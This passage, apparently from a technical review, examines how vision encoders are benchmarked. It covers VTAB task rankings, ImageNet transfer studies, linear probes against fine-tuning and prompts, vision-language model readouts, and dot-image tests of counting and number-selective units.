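The ranking is also more stable when the models' scores are far apart. The 18 methods averaged between 31.9% and 67.5%, and modest changes in the weights given to the tasks can't reverse a gap of 30 points. Zhai and colleagues found that some sets of five tasks reproduced the full ranking almost perfectly (τ of about 0.96), and CLEVR counting was in all ten of the best such sets that they list. But they warn that this worked because the methods were so different, and that a short suite may be less reliable for fine distinctions between similar models. Dehghani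 and colleagues found a similar pattern in a suite of language tasks. The order at the top kept changing with the choice of tasks, while the weakest designs didn't reach the top five under any of the selections they tabulated.

The 2019 results show both effects. The network trained on labels plus rotation still ranks first when the three groups have equal weight. The network trained on rotation alone, which came seventh out of 18 overall, is a better choice for someone who cares only about structured tasks. In the light sweep with 1,000 labels, ten of the 18 methods finished first or joint first on at least one task, some by a few tenths of a point.

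One of those wins is probably meaningless. On the retina task, two image-generating networks tied for first with 1,000 labels, both scoring 73.6%. Several of the weakest networks in the study got exactly the same score on this task, even with all the training labels. The most likely explanation is that 73.6% of the retinas are healthy and these networks always answered "no disease".

A suite is meant to predict results on tasks outside it, and Zhai and colleagues tested how well VTAB does this. They held out one task at a time, ranked 16 methods by their average score on the rest of VTAB, and compared that ranking with the one on the held-out task. They did the same with the Visual Decathlon, an older suite of ten tasks, nine of which use natural images. The average correlation between rankings was 0.76 for VTAB and 0.70 for the Decathlon. So VTAB's wider range of tasks helped, though the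 VTAB ranking still had about one in eight pairs of methods in the wrong order for a held-out task.

### Whether a better ImageNet network is better elsewhere

Before suites like VTAB, researchers mostly assumed that a network with a higher ImageNet score would do better on other tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) were the first to test this systematically, in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained 16 network designs, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, using the same recipe and tested them on 12 other datasets, including food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, textures and scenes.

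ImageNet accuracy predicted average accuracy on the 12 datasets almost perfectly. The correlation was 0.99 with a linear classifier on frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning. (They correlated log-odds instead of raw percentages, because a gain from 98% to 99% halves the errors and a gain from 50% to 51% hardly changes them.)

The 0.99 correlation depended on training the networks with a common recipe. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available versions of the networks, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct answer. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their combined effect on the transfer scores of frozen features was as large as the difference between the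 best and the worst of the 16 designs. After fine-tuning, the effect was small. The ImageNet scores of two downloaded networks are therefore a poor guide to which one has the better frozen features.

The study also tests separately whether a network's weights and its design carry over to new datasets. On photographs of cars, the best design reached 92.7% accuracy from scratch and 93.3% with ImageNet weights, and on aircraft 88.8% and 89.0%. The weights added little accuracy even on cars, although ImageNet contains more photographs of cars than the car dataset does. ImageNet sorts them into only ten classes, while the car dataset has 196. Better designs still did better on both datasets, so the design carried over even where the weights barely improved accuracy. The weights did make training about 17 times faster on average across the datasets.

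All 12 datasets test recognition of what is in a picture, not how many things there are or where they are. In 2021 the team that built CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, made the related criticism that the 12 overlap too much with ImageNet. They reported results on the 12 first, to avoid suspicion that they had picked datasets to suit their model, and then on a wider suite of 27. The wider suite added reading text in images, recognising places, facial expressions, actions and traffic signs, and several tasks from VTAB, including CLEVR counting and KITTI distance. The team trained linear classifiers on frozen features from 66 networks.

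Among the older networks, BiT-M had a higher average than SimCLRv2 on the 12 datasets but a lower one on the 27. BiT-M was trained with labels from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, while SimCLRv2 was trained without labels. Label-free networks in general did noticeably better on the wider suite.

CLIP's lead over the best earlier network also grew, from 2.6 points to 5. This gain is harder to interpret, because the CLIP team added several of the new tasks after noticing that their networks could do them. That objection applies less to the swap between BiT-M and SimCLRv2, since the team had built neither. The extra tasks also did not all favour CLIP. It scored lower than the best ImageNet network on six of the 27 datasets, including counting.

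Kornblith's result also depends on where the images come from. ImageNet gains hardly carried over to four of the six real applications that Fang and colleagues tested. The two exceptions were microscope images of proteins, where a ten-point gain on ImageNet went with a gain of about 2.9 points, and camera-trap photographs of animals, where it went with a gain of 1.1 points. For photographs of cassava leaf diseases, which look much more like ImageNet images, the gain was 0.2 points. Visual resemblance to the pre-training data was therefore a bad predictor of whether better ImageNet networks would help.

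A difference in procedure does not seem to explain the conflict with Kornblith and colleagues, because Fang and colleagues found the same strong correlation when they ran CIFAR-10, one of the earlier 12 datasets, through their own set-up. The numbers of classes and training images did not explain it either. Fang and colleagues favour the explanation that the 12 datasets came from the web and the six they tested did not. That seems reasonable, but six datasets are too few to isolate one cause, and these also differ from the 12 in subject, camera and purpose.

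The flat results don't all have the same cause. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, Fang's experiment used 21,600 labels, and every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%, which left little room for improvement. CLEVR counting with 70,000 labels had the same problem. EuroSAT is also a VTAB task, and with only 1,000 labels there was still a clear gap between the from-scratch network, at 84.8%, and the supervised one, at 95.3%.

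Fang and colleagues' most useful result for building dataset suites comes from predicting each network's score on one dataset from its ImageNet accuracy and its average score on the other five applications. The average added significant information beyond ImageNet accuracy for every dataset except EuroSAT. Even across six very different applications, the scores had something in common that ImageNet accuracy did not capture, which is the best reason to report an average over many datasets.

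### How researchers score encoders in 2026

An encoder is a feature extractor that usually feeds a larger system. Two papers from 2026 give examples of how researchers score encoders today, though they can't represent the whole field. The two differ in a way that matters for counting.

In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), from the carmaker Xpeng's robotics team, compare two versions of their own encoder with five others of similar size. The tests include ImageNet classification, matching images to captions, labelling every pixel of a scene, estimating depth, and seven robot tasks such as picking an object out of a bin. They also attach each encoder to the same language model and test each combination on 22 question-answering benchmarks. These tests cover far more kinds of task than VTAB and drop its rule that every task must be classification with 1,000 labelled training examples.

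Neither CLEVR nor dSprites is in the list. Depth estimation and robot control need spatial information, so they cover part of what the structured group tested. The main test of counting is CountBenchQA, one of the 22 question-answering benchmarks. The last column below is the average of the other 21.

| Encoder | ImageNet linear probe | Depth error (lower is better) | Robot tasks | CountBenchQA | Average of 22 | Average without CountBenchQA |
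|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 87.1% | 0.320 | 81.7% | 50.3% | 58.9 | 59.3 |
| PE-Core | 87.2% | 0.611 | 72.2% | 56.7% | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 87.5% | 0.459 | 68.8% | 90.6% | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| GenLIP | 71.3% | 0.484 | 78.1% | 65.5% | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| C-RADIOv4 | 87.3% | 0.295 | 85.5% | 62.6% | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| IronViT (softmax) | 87.4% | 0.339 | 86.1% | 70.2% | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| IronViT (hybrid) | 87.1% | 0.343 | 84.7% | 72.3% | 66.1 | 65.8 |

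ImageNet accuracy is almost no help in choosing between these seven encoders. Six of them score within half a point of each other on ImageNet, but their results on other tasks differ widely. SigLIP2 has the best ImageNet score and the worst robot score. GenLIP is 16 points behind the rest on ImageNet but beats PE-Core and SigLIP2 on the robot tasks.

The counting benchmark has a large effect on the question-answering average. SigLIP2 leads the next encoder by 18 points on it, which puts SigLIP2 second overall. Without that benchmark, SigLIP2 is fifth. This is the effect that Dehghani and colleagues describe, here in a suite with more tasks than VTAB, and it arises because the encoders are so close on the other 21 benchmarks. Which ranking to use depends on whether one thinks counting belongs in the average. The counting score alone is more useful for choosing an encoder that needs to count,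 and the last column may be better for other uses.

A CountBenchQA score is also harder to attribute to the encoder than a VTAB score. A language model produces the answer, and in the second stage of training Huang and colleagues updated the encoder's weights along with the rest of the model. All seven encoders had the same language model, training data and schedule, so the comparison is fair. But DINOv3's score of 50% doesn't show whether its features lack the count or the language model failed to extract it.

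The second paper, *VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026), proposes a way to train networks without labels and tests it on 15 datasets. The paper classes eight as in-domain, such as flowers, pets, cars and ImageNet itself. Six are from other domains: textures, galaxies, chest X-rays, aerial views, retinas and scans of organs. The last one tests pixel labelling. None of the 15 tests whether a network can count objects or estimate a position, angle or distance.

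With the same network design, VISReg scored lower than DINO, an earlier label-free method, on a set of mostly familiar datasets (79.1% against 83.1% on average) and slightly higher on the six other domains (70.2% against 69.6%). Wu and colleagues take the second result as a sign that VISReg learns more general features. The evidence is modest even for those domains, because the lead is 0.6 points and DINO is ahead on two of the six. The result also covers only new kinds of image, with the same kind of question asked about each. In VTAB, the order of label-trained and label-free networks reversed when the question changed from what an image shows to how its contents are arranged, and a suite without structured tasks can't detect such a reversal.

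## How the choice of readout changes the verdict

A score on a downstream task measures both a feature extractor and the readout that turns its features into answers, so changing the readout can turn a pass into a fail. For instance, CLIP's image encoders count the objects correctly in more than half of CLEVR scenes with a linear probe, but in only about a fifth with text prompts. Researchers disagree about which kind of score to trust, mainly because they want to know different things.

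### Linear probes against fine-tuning

Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned every network in their main VTAB study, then repeated the comparison by training only a linear layer on top of the frozen networks. With 1,000 labels per task, the average accuracy of the network pre-trained on ImageNet labels fell from 65.6% to 57.3%. Some drop was expected, since a linear layer has far fewer parameters to train than a full network. The frozen network still scored well above the from-scratch baseline, which averaged 42.1%.

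Switching from linear probes to fine-tuning changed the ranking of some networks and the gaps between others. With linear probes, a network taken from an image generator averaged 43.3% and beat two self-supervised networks, one trained to predict how patches of a photograph were arranged and the other to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. After fine-tuning, both self-supervised networks were clearly ahead of it. Two other networks, trained on a tenth of the ImageNet labels plus a self-supervised task, trailed the network trained on all the labels by four or five points with probes, but by one or two points after fine-tuning.

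Zhai and colleagues infer that these features hold useful information that a linear classifier cannot separate. They call linear evaluation a poor proxy for how few labels a network needs to learn a new task, which is what VTAB tries to measure. The two readouts agreed least on many of the specialised and structured tasks, the groups furthest from ImageNet.

Radford and colleagues chose linear probes for CLIP two years later because of the same limitation. Fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset, so it can make up for what pre-training failed to teach, and the failure may not show in the final score. A linear probe is too inflexible to do this. They also had to compare 66 networks on 27 datasets, which meant 1,782 evaluations, and fine-tuning has many more settings to tune fairly than a linear classifier does.

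In VTAB's heavy sweep, a network trained from scratch on 1,000 labelled scenes counted CLEVR objects with 66.0% accuracy, while one fine-tuned from ImageNet weights on the same number of scenes reached 78.8%. Because the first network reached its accuracy without pretrained features, the second network's score doesn't show whether its features encoded the object count before fine-tuning.

Probes can also mislead anyone who plans to fine-tune, because their rankings partly reflect how conveniently the features are arranged for a probe. Kornblith and colleagues found that some minor training choices changed the scores of frozen features a great deal but had little effect after fine-tuning.

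Each readout answers its own question, and a language model can serve as a readout with or without extra training on the task.

| Readout | What learns from the task's labels | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One linear layer | Do the frozen features already hold the answer in a form a weighted sum can pick up? |
| Fine-tuning | The whole network | How good is a system that starts from these weights and sees n labels? |
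| Zero-shot prompts | Nothing | Do the text features for each answer line up with the right image features? |
| Language model as it comes | Nothing | Can this language model find the answer in the features and put it into words? |
| Language model tuned on the task | The language model and its connection to the image network | Do the frozen features hold the answer in any form that a large network can learn to use? |

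If the goal is a working block counter and 1,000 labelled scenes are available, fine-tuning scores are the relevant measure. To find out whether training on photographs taught a network anything about number, researchers should keep the network frozen and run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

### CLIP's counting scores

Radford and colleagues tested counting on 2,500 CLEVR images, using 2,000 to train the probes and 500 to test them. With eight possible answers, random guessing gives 12.5% accuracy. The table shows five of CLIP's image networks, ordered by probe score. Three are ResNets, and the two marked ViT are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence.

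| CLIP image network | Linear probe | Zero-shot prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 52.5% | 17.0% | 35.5 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 53.8% | 17.6% | 36.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.1% | 23.4% | 33.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 57.8% | 24.3% | 33.5 |

With 500 test images, each score could be off by about four points through chance alone, so the smaller differences within a column could be due to chance. The differences between columns are much too large for that. The best network also depends on the column, since ResNet-101 has the lowest probe score and the highest zero-shot score.

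Neither score is good, since the from-scratch network that Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned beat all five probes with half as many labelled scenes. Still, the probe scores are far above guessing, as is the 43.2% that Radford and colleagues got from an ordinary ResNet trained on ImageNet labels. Johnson and colleagues were more pessimistic about frozen ImageNet features, but they used a different readout, and their questions were harder because many were about a subset of the objects. A probe can also get part of its score by responding to the coloured area in the image, so 50% to 58% probably overstates how much these features encode number itself.

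The accuracy gap between prompts and probes is unusually wide for counting. Across the 27 datasets, zero-shot accuracy with prompts was mostly 10 to 25 points below that of a probe, and the two were strongly correlated (0.82). Since both readouts are linear classifiers on image features, a good probe's accuracy is a rough upper limit on what prompts can achieve. When prompts fall far below that limit, the most likely cause is that the text embeddings for "three" and "four" don't align with the directions along which the image features vary with number.

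For the vision transformers, a second possible cause is CLIP's last step, which projects the features into the space that images share with text. The probes read the features just before this projection, but the prompts work only after it, and the projection may discard some of the count information. A probe trained on the projected features would separate the two explanations.

Better prompt wording is unlikely to close a gap of 30 points. On ImageNet, putting each label in the phrase "A photo of a …" added 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5. Radford and colleagues estimated that CLIP's prompts were as useful as anywhere from less than one to 184 labelled examples per class, depending on the dataset.

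CLIP's training gives a plausible reason for the weak prompts. The text network only has to help pick out an image's own caption from the 32,768 captions in a batch, and a caption like "dogs playing in a yard" usually does that without a number. Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, added training in which the number did matter. They took images whose captions state a count and made a false copy of each caption with the wrong number, so that a picture of three dogs came with "six dogs" as well as "three dogs". They then continued CLIP's ordinary training with an extra loss:

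extra loss = −log [ exp(s_true) / ( exp(s_true) + exp(s_false) ) ]

where s_true and s_false are the model's similarity scores between the image and the two captions. If the model cannot tell the captions apart, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and it approaches zero as the true caption pulls ahead. Everything except the number is the same in both captions, so the model can lower this loss only by linking number words to what is in the image.

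The training made CLIP's zero-shot readout much better at choosing the right number on CountBench, a new set of web images showing two to ten objects, and largely preserved CLIP's other abilities. The gain alone doesn't show whether the image features changed or the text network learned what number words mean. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but CountBench is still used as the source of CountBenchQA, on which SigLIP2 with a language model attached scored 90.6% in the 2026 comparison by Huang and colleagues.

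### Tasks that zero-shot averages leave out

*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) uses both zero-shot prompts and linear probes to test CLIP-style models trained on up to about 11 million captioned images. It excludes 11 VTAB datasets from the zero-shot tests because such models are known to do no better than guessing on them. The excluded datasets include all the structured tasks, such as CLEVR counting, and the retina and lymph node tasks. The structured tasks remain in the linear probe tests.

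Leaving out a task on which every model guesses is reasonable, because it would only add noise to the average. It is less clear that counting is such a task. The lowest zero-shot score in the table above, 17.0%, is about three standard errors above the chance level of 12.5%, so CLIP's prompts carried a little information about number. Char's models trained on far fewer images than CLIP's 400 million and may have been at chance.

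The zero-shot average covers only recognition and retrieval, so it doesn't reflect the failure of prompts on every task about how a scene is arranged. It also wouldn't rise if a new model learned to count from prompts.

One study combined five sizes of image network with six sizes of text network. For most image networks, zero-shot performance rose with the size of the text network, peaked and then fell. Linear probe scores rose or levelled off. A researcher relying on zero-shot results would therefore choose a medium-sized text network, but the probe results give no reason to avoid the largest.

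Char and colleagues trace the fall to overfitting by the text network. They reversed it by applying stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, to that network. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, 30 for prompts and 31 for probes, which could explain some of the contrast. This is probably not the main cause, since the fall appeared in every group of tasks they examined, but we can't infer from the study how zero-shot counting would have responded.

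### A language model as the readout

A vision-language model is a convenient readout for almost any task because it answers written questions. Its connector, a small network, converts the image features into a form the language model accepts.

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this readout with probes on a simple counting task, using generated scenes with one to four objects, where guessing gives 25% accuracy.

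| Model | Linear probe on the image features | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 96.6% | 25.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 96.6% | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion weights | 93.0% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | 93.1% | 73.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion weights | 94.4% | 81.2% |

BLIP-2's answers were no better than guesses, although a probe could read the count from its image features almost perfectly. InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 with extra training on following instructions, had the same probe score and answered correctly 82% of the time. The image features would have seemed to contain no information about number if judged only by BLIP-2's answers. In LLaVA-1.5, the version with the larger language model counted worse than the version with the smaller one, although their image features were nearly identical.

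Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels to check that a probe could not score well just by memorising its training examples. The comparison still favours the probes, which trained on labelled scenes from the same task while the language models answered without any, so part of the gap between them comes from that training.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, mostly avoided this problem by reading the features without training a probe. In one of their tasks, the model sees a dot on one image and four lettered dots on another, and must pick the lettered dot that marks the matching point. The direct readout picks the one whose features are most similar to those at the first dot. Only judging which object is nearer needed a trained readout. They tested four image networks, each frozen and attached to the same language model, and trained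 only the connector. The table shows the results for DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels.

| Task | Features read directly | Same network inside a vision-language model | Vision-language model given a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in two pictures of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same use, such as handles | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
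| Say which object is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Pick the picture showing a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

On four of the six tasks, the vision-language model scored lower than it did with a blank image, or less than half a point higher. It also scored lower than the direct readout on every task, as did the other three networks.

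The ranking changed as well. In *Hidden in plain sight*, DINOv2 was the best of the four encoders on five of the six tasks when Fu and colleagues read the features directly, but it never produced the best vision-language model. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2026 comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which DINOv3, from the same family, had the lowest CountBenchQA score of seven encoders. But none of Fu and colleagues' six tasks involves counting, so the parallel is only suggestive.

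Fu and colleagues then tested which part of the model was limiting performance. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. They also fine-tuned the image network, the connector and the language model separately, using 5,000 examples of each task and the same number of adjustable weights for each part. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, which suggests that the features were good enough but the language model used them poorly.

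The direct readouts had an advantage, because a person who knew that the task was to match points chose a similarity comparison for it, while the language model had to work out from the question what to compare and which dot was "B". A later paper, *DepthLM*, suggests that this accounts for some of the language model's failure. Its vision-language models, trained on text answers with no change of design, learned to estimate distances in metres about as accurately as pure vision models. The main obstacles were showing the model which pixel the question meant and handling differences between cameras.

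Some of the missing performance can be recovered without training. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that models from four families (LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL) performed better when a mask highlighted the image regions that their deeper layers had already picked out as evidence.

A language model can also make an image network look better than it is. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) weakened the image features in three CLIP-based models by blocking part of the processing that gives each patch its context. The language model could largely make up for the loss. A high score from a vision-language model is therefore also ambiguous, and the blank-image test doesn't resolve this because it only catches answers that need no image.

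### Comparing encoders through the same language model

Language models may still be useful for ranking image networks if every network is paired with the same one. The usual method is to score the combined models on general question-answering benchmarks, and *AVA-Bench* (Mai, Chowdhury et al., 2025) identifies two problems with it. First, the language model may have trained on questions unlike those in the test. Second, a single question can require several abilities. To count the yellow dogs to the left of a stop sign, a model must recognise colours, locate objects, judge positions and count, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of these failed.

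AVA-Bench tests 14 abilities separately, including counting, locating objects, judging depth and reading text. It has 218,000 image-question pairs from 26 datasets, and each pair is meant to test one ability. For example, when a question about depth would also require finding the object, the image has a box drawn around it. All the image networks judged relative positions almost equally well with these boxes, but without them the scores spread out and the ranking closely followed how well each network could locate objects.

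The counting part has 13,600 pairs, drawn from photographs of cars, crowds and everyday objects. Its designers balanced the examples across count ranges and object types, so that a model couldn't do well by learning, for example, that pictures of apples usually contain seven. VTAB uses plain accuracy, but they score counting by the error relative to the true count, so being off by one is much worse for three objects than for fifty.

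For each ability, 80% of the pairs are for training and 20% for testing, with the same object classes and ranges of answers in both. The image network stays frozen while the connector and the language model train on the ability. This is closer to a large, flexible probe than to ordinary use of a vision-language model, and it means that a poor score can't be explained by the language model never having trained on the task. But because the test images closely resemble the training images, the counting score doesn't measure whether the readout would work on a new domain or on counts outside the trained range.

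Most published comparisons use language models with at least 7 billion weights. Mai and colleagues found that a model with 0.5 billion weights ranked the image networks similarly and needed about an eighth of the computing time. Results in *Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) mostly agree. They attached frozen image networks to language models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and averaged scores on 14 benchmarks. Nine of the image networks appear with both language models, and only three of the 36 possible pairs change order.

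The clearest of the three reversals involves CLIP and AIMv2, which learned by predicting image patches and captions. AIMv2 scored 55.7 to CLIP's 53.1 with the smaller language model, but 58.6 to CLIP's 58.8 with the larger one. About two thirds of AIMv2's lead with the smaller model came from a single captioning benchmark. A small language model therefore seems good enough to separate strong image networks from weak ones, but a difference of two or three points may not hold with a different language model.

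Whether the image network stays frozen matters much more. Fang, Lan and colleagues also tested a set-up in which the image network is trained along with the language model. On questions about charts, their network, GenLIP, beat CLIP by 18.7 points when both image networks were frozen and by 4.1 points when both were trainable. On a benchmark of reading text in images, its lead shrank from 33.9 points to 7.2. This is the masking effect that Radford and colleagues described, though the two set-ups also processed images differently, so unfreezing may not explain the whole change.

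## Counting tasks on images made for the purpose

Even with a fixed readout, a counting score depends on which confounds the test images contain. Photographs contain many. For example, a picture of forty cars usually shows a car park, and a car pictured alone usually fills more of the frame. The simplest controlled images are dots on a plain background, drawn by a program that controls the number of dots and what else varies.

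### Why dot images give the count away

The program picks a count n, places n discs at random without overlap and stores n as the label. Everything other than n should either stay the same in every image or vary at random, so that it carries no information about n, but this is impossible with discs.

Suppose every disc is black and has radius r. One disc covers πr² pixels, so n discs cover

A = nπr²

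and n = A/(πr²). Features that record only the amount of black in the image therefore determine the count, and a linear probe can extract it. Write x for A/(πr²), and give the answer "k" a weight of 2k and a constant of −k². The score for k is then

2kx − k² = x² − (x − k)²

which is highest for the k nearest to x. This probe is right every time, although nothing in it depends on there being separate discs.

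Shrinking each of the n discs to a radius of r/√n keeps their total area fixed. The perimeters then add up to n × 2πr/√n = 2πr√n, which grows with the count. The early layers of image networks respond strongly to edges, so the sum of their responses roughly follows the total perimeter, and the count can again be estimated from that sum. Fixing the total perimeter instead makes the total area shrink as the count rises.

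| What stays the same | Radius of each disc | Total area | Total perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each disc | r | nπr² | 2πrn |
| Total area | r/√n | πr² | 2πr√n |
| Total perimeter | r/n | πr²/n | 2πr |

No other choice of radius helps while the discs within an image are equal. If n discs have total perimeter P and total area A, then P²/(4πA) = n for any radius, so area and perimeter together always determine the count. Mixing sizes weakens this relationship because the ratio is then less than the number of discs. For example, an image with two discs of radius 10 and 55 has a ratio of 1.35, and adding a third of radius 35 raises it to only 2.30.

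Position also gives two similar cues. Adding discs to a frame of fixed size puts them closer together, unless the program keeps the spacing constant, in which case the group covers a larger region.

Since no single set of images excludes every shortcut, researchers make several sets with different controls and require a model to succeed on all of them. For example, a readout trained on equal-sized discs may learn to use their total area instead of their number. It will still be right on new images of equal-sized discs, but it will give the same answer for every image when total area is held constant, and rank the images in reverse order when total perimeter is held constant. A readout that uses number does equally well on all three sets.

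The strictest version of the test is to train the readout on one set of images and test it on the others. Training on a mixture of sets is weaker because a flexible network could learn a different rule for each set, or use P²/(4πA), where P is the total perimeter and A the total area, which gives the correct count for every set of equal discs. At least one set should therefore have discs of mixed sizes.

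Another approach is to measure the influence of the other cues. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) asked people and neural networks to choose the image with more dots. The images varied in number and in other features over a planned range, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choices. This can also reveal partial reliance on area, which a pass-or-fail test across sets hides and which people may show too.

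### Counts the readout has not seen

A classifier trained to count three to ten blocks has no usable output for eleven, so testing on counts held out of training requires a different kind of output.

Regression is the simplest readout, because its single numerical output can in principle go beyond the training range. Suppose the training scenes contain three to seven blocks, in equal proportions, and the test scenes contain eight, nine or ten, also in equal proportions. A readout that always outputs five, the training mean, is off by four on average. One that counts correctly up to seven and outputs seven for anything larger is off by two. An average error of two on the test scenes is therefore no evidence of extrapolation, even though it is half the error of the constant output.

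In a "which has more" test, the readout receives two images and picks the one with the higher count. There are always two possible answers, whatever the counts are. Both test images should have counts from the held-out range, because a readout that treats all counts above seven alike will still correctly pick nine over four.

Researchers who study animals use a third format, the bisection task. The subject learns to give one response to small numbers and another to large ones, and the researchers then test it on the numbers in between. The task measures interpolation, which is usually easier than extrapolation.

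Testing on a held-out range of counts does not remove confounds. If the discs are all the same size, their total area stays exactly proportional to n beyond the training range, so a regression on area extrapolates perfectly. The test therefore needs both the unseen counts and the several image sets.

### Number units in networks that never learned to count

Researchers have also used dot images to test networks trained only to classify objects. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network with eight convolutional layers on ImageNet categories, removed the classifier and showed the remaining network 336 images of 1 to 30 dots. The images came in three sets. The first had dots of about the same size, the second kept the total area at 1,200 pixels and the average spacing nearly constant, and the third had varied shapes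 inside an outline of constant size. Each set had seven images for each number of dots.

Nasr and colleagues then examined each of the 37,632 units, or outputs, of the last layer using an analysis of variance, which tests whether average responses differ between groups. They called a unit number-selective if its response differed significantly between counts but not between image sets, and if the effect of the count did not depend significantly on the set. They found 3,601 such units, or 9.6%. Each responded most to one preferred count and less to counts further away, much as number-sensitive neurons do in monkeys.

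They also trained a small network on the responses of these units to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new images. The paper gives chance as 50%, which is correct if half the pairs match. But the second image had 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.3 or 1.6 times as many dots as the first, and if all five ratios were equally common, always answering "different" would score 80%. The network did distinguish between the ratios, answering "same" most often when the counts were equal and less often as they moved apart, but the 81% is hard to interpret without knowing how common each ratio was.

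Peter Gordon of Columbia University objected in Scientific American's *An AI System Spontaneously Develops Baby-Like Ability to Gauge Big and Small* (2019) that such a network responds to low-level properties like lines and shading, and that pictures of ten dots simply resemble each other. The three image sets partly address this objection. By the formulas above, thirty dots have a total perimeter of about 1,320 pixels in the equal-size set and 670 in the equal-area set. A unit that measured perimeter would respond quite differently to the two sets, and the statistical test should reject it if the test is sensitive enough to detect the difference.

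In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhang and Wu argued that the earlier analysis used too few images to identify number-selective units reliably. A unit qualifies only if the test finds no difference in its responses between image sets, and with seven images per combination the test can easily miss a real difference. When they repeated the analysis with 20 images per combination, only about 2% of units qualified, and with 80 none did. They also ran the original procedure on an untrained version of the network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units qualified, more than in the trained network. The NeurIPS reviewers accepted the criticism, and the conference's *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks Meta Review* (2020) describes the earlier analysis as flawed.

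The drop to zero probably overstates the case a little. With enough images, the test detects tiny differences between sets, so a result of zero means only that every unit's response depends at least slightly on the image set. The layer as a whole might still encode number. The criterion can be met, though, since Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to count dots, and about 60% of its units still qualified with 100 images per combination.

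Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, interpreted units in untrained networks in the opposite way. They shuffled the weights of the filters in every convolutional layer of AlexNet to destroy what it had learned, then tested it on three image sets with 1 to 30 dots. They found number-tuned units and proposed them as a possible origin of the number sense in newborn animals. The group published a longer study in 2021. The two interpretations differ mainly on whether the units would still be number-tuned when tested with Zhang and Wu's larger samples.

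If number-selective units turn up in a network with random weights, finding them in a pre-trained network is no evidence that pre-training taught it anything about number. Cho and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence without relying on selected units. They found that AlexNet features supported "which has more" judgements almost equally well with trained and random weights.

Dots on a blank background may be a special case, though, because the network doesn't have to separate them from a complex background. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, a follow-up from 2023, did find a difference between pre-trained and untrained AlexNet when the images were real scenes. The paper suggests that training on photographs helps the network separate objects from their background, which it needs to do before the number of objects can affect the features. If that is right, tests on dot images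 underestimate the benefit of pre-training for counting in photographs.

Zhang and Wu trained a network on 9,600 dot images to give one of 16 counts (1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30). It was 95.6% accurate on new images from the same three sets. When object sizes varied 50% more than in training, accuracy was still 95.3% for one dot and 88.3% for four, but it fell steadily to 36.3% for thirty. Zhang and Wu conclude that the network had not acquired an abstract idea of number. But its average accuracy over the 16 counts was still about 64%, against 6% for guessing, so it seems to have learned something that tracks number and gradually becomes less accurate as sizes change.

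### Telling few from many across image sets

Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the bisection task to modern networks, with transfer between image sets as the main test. They generated images of white circles on a black background and trained each network to answer "few" for one or two circles and "many" for six or seven. They then tested the networks on three, four and five circles as well. The networks were ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B, Swin-T (a transformer that merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage) and, as a baseline, a small network with two hidden layers and no components designed for images.

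All the models started from random weights and saw only 400 training images per set. The study therefore tests whether a model design can learn number from little data. It doesn't test pre-trained features, and Kajić and Nematzadeh suggest that pre-training on larger and more varied images might help.

They used six image sets. Here are the error rates on new images of one, two, six and seven circles when training and test images came from the same set:

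| Image set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-T | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed sizes | 3.3% | 11.8% | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| Equal size | 0.0% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| Equal total area | 0.9% | 20.1% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Equal total area, outlines only | 0.9% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 36.6% |
| Equal total perimeter | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Equal total perimeter, outlines only | 9.3% | 37.9% | 6.8% | 37.9% |

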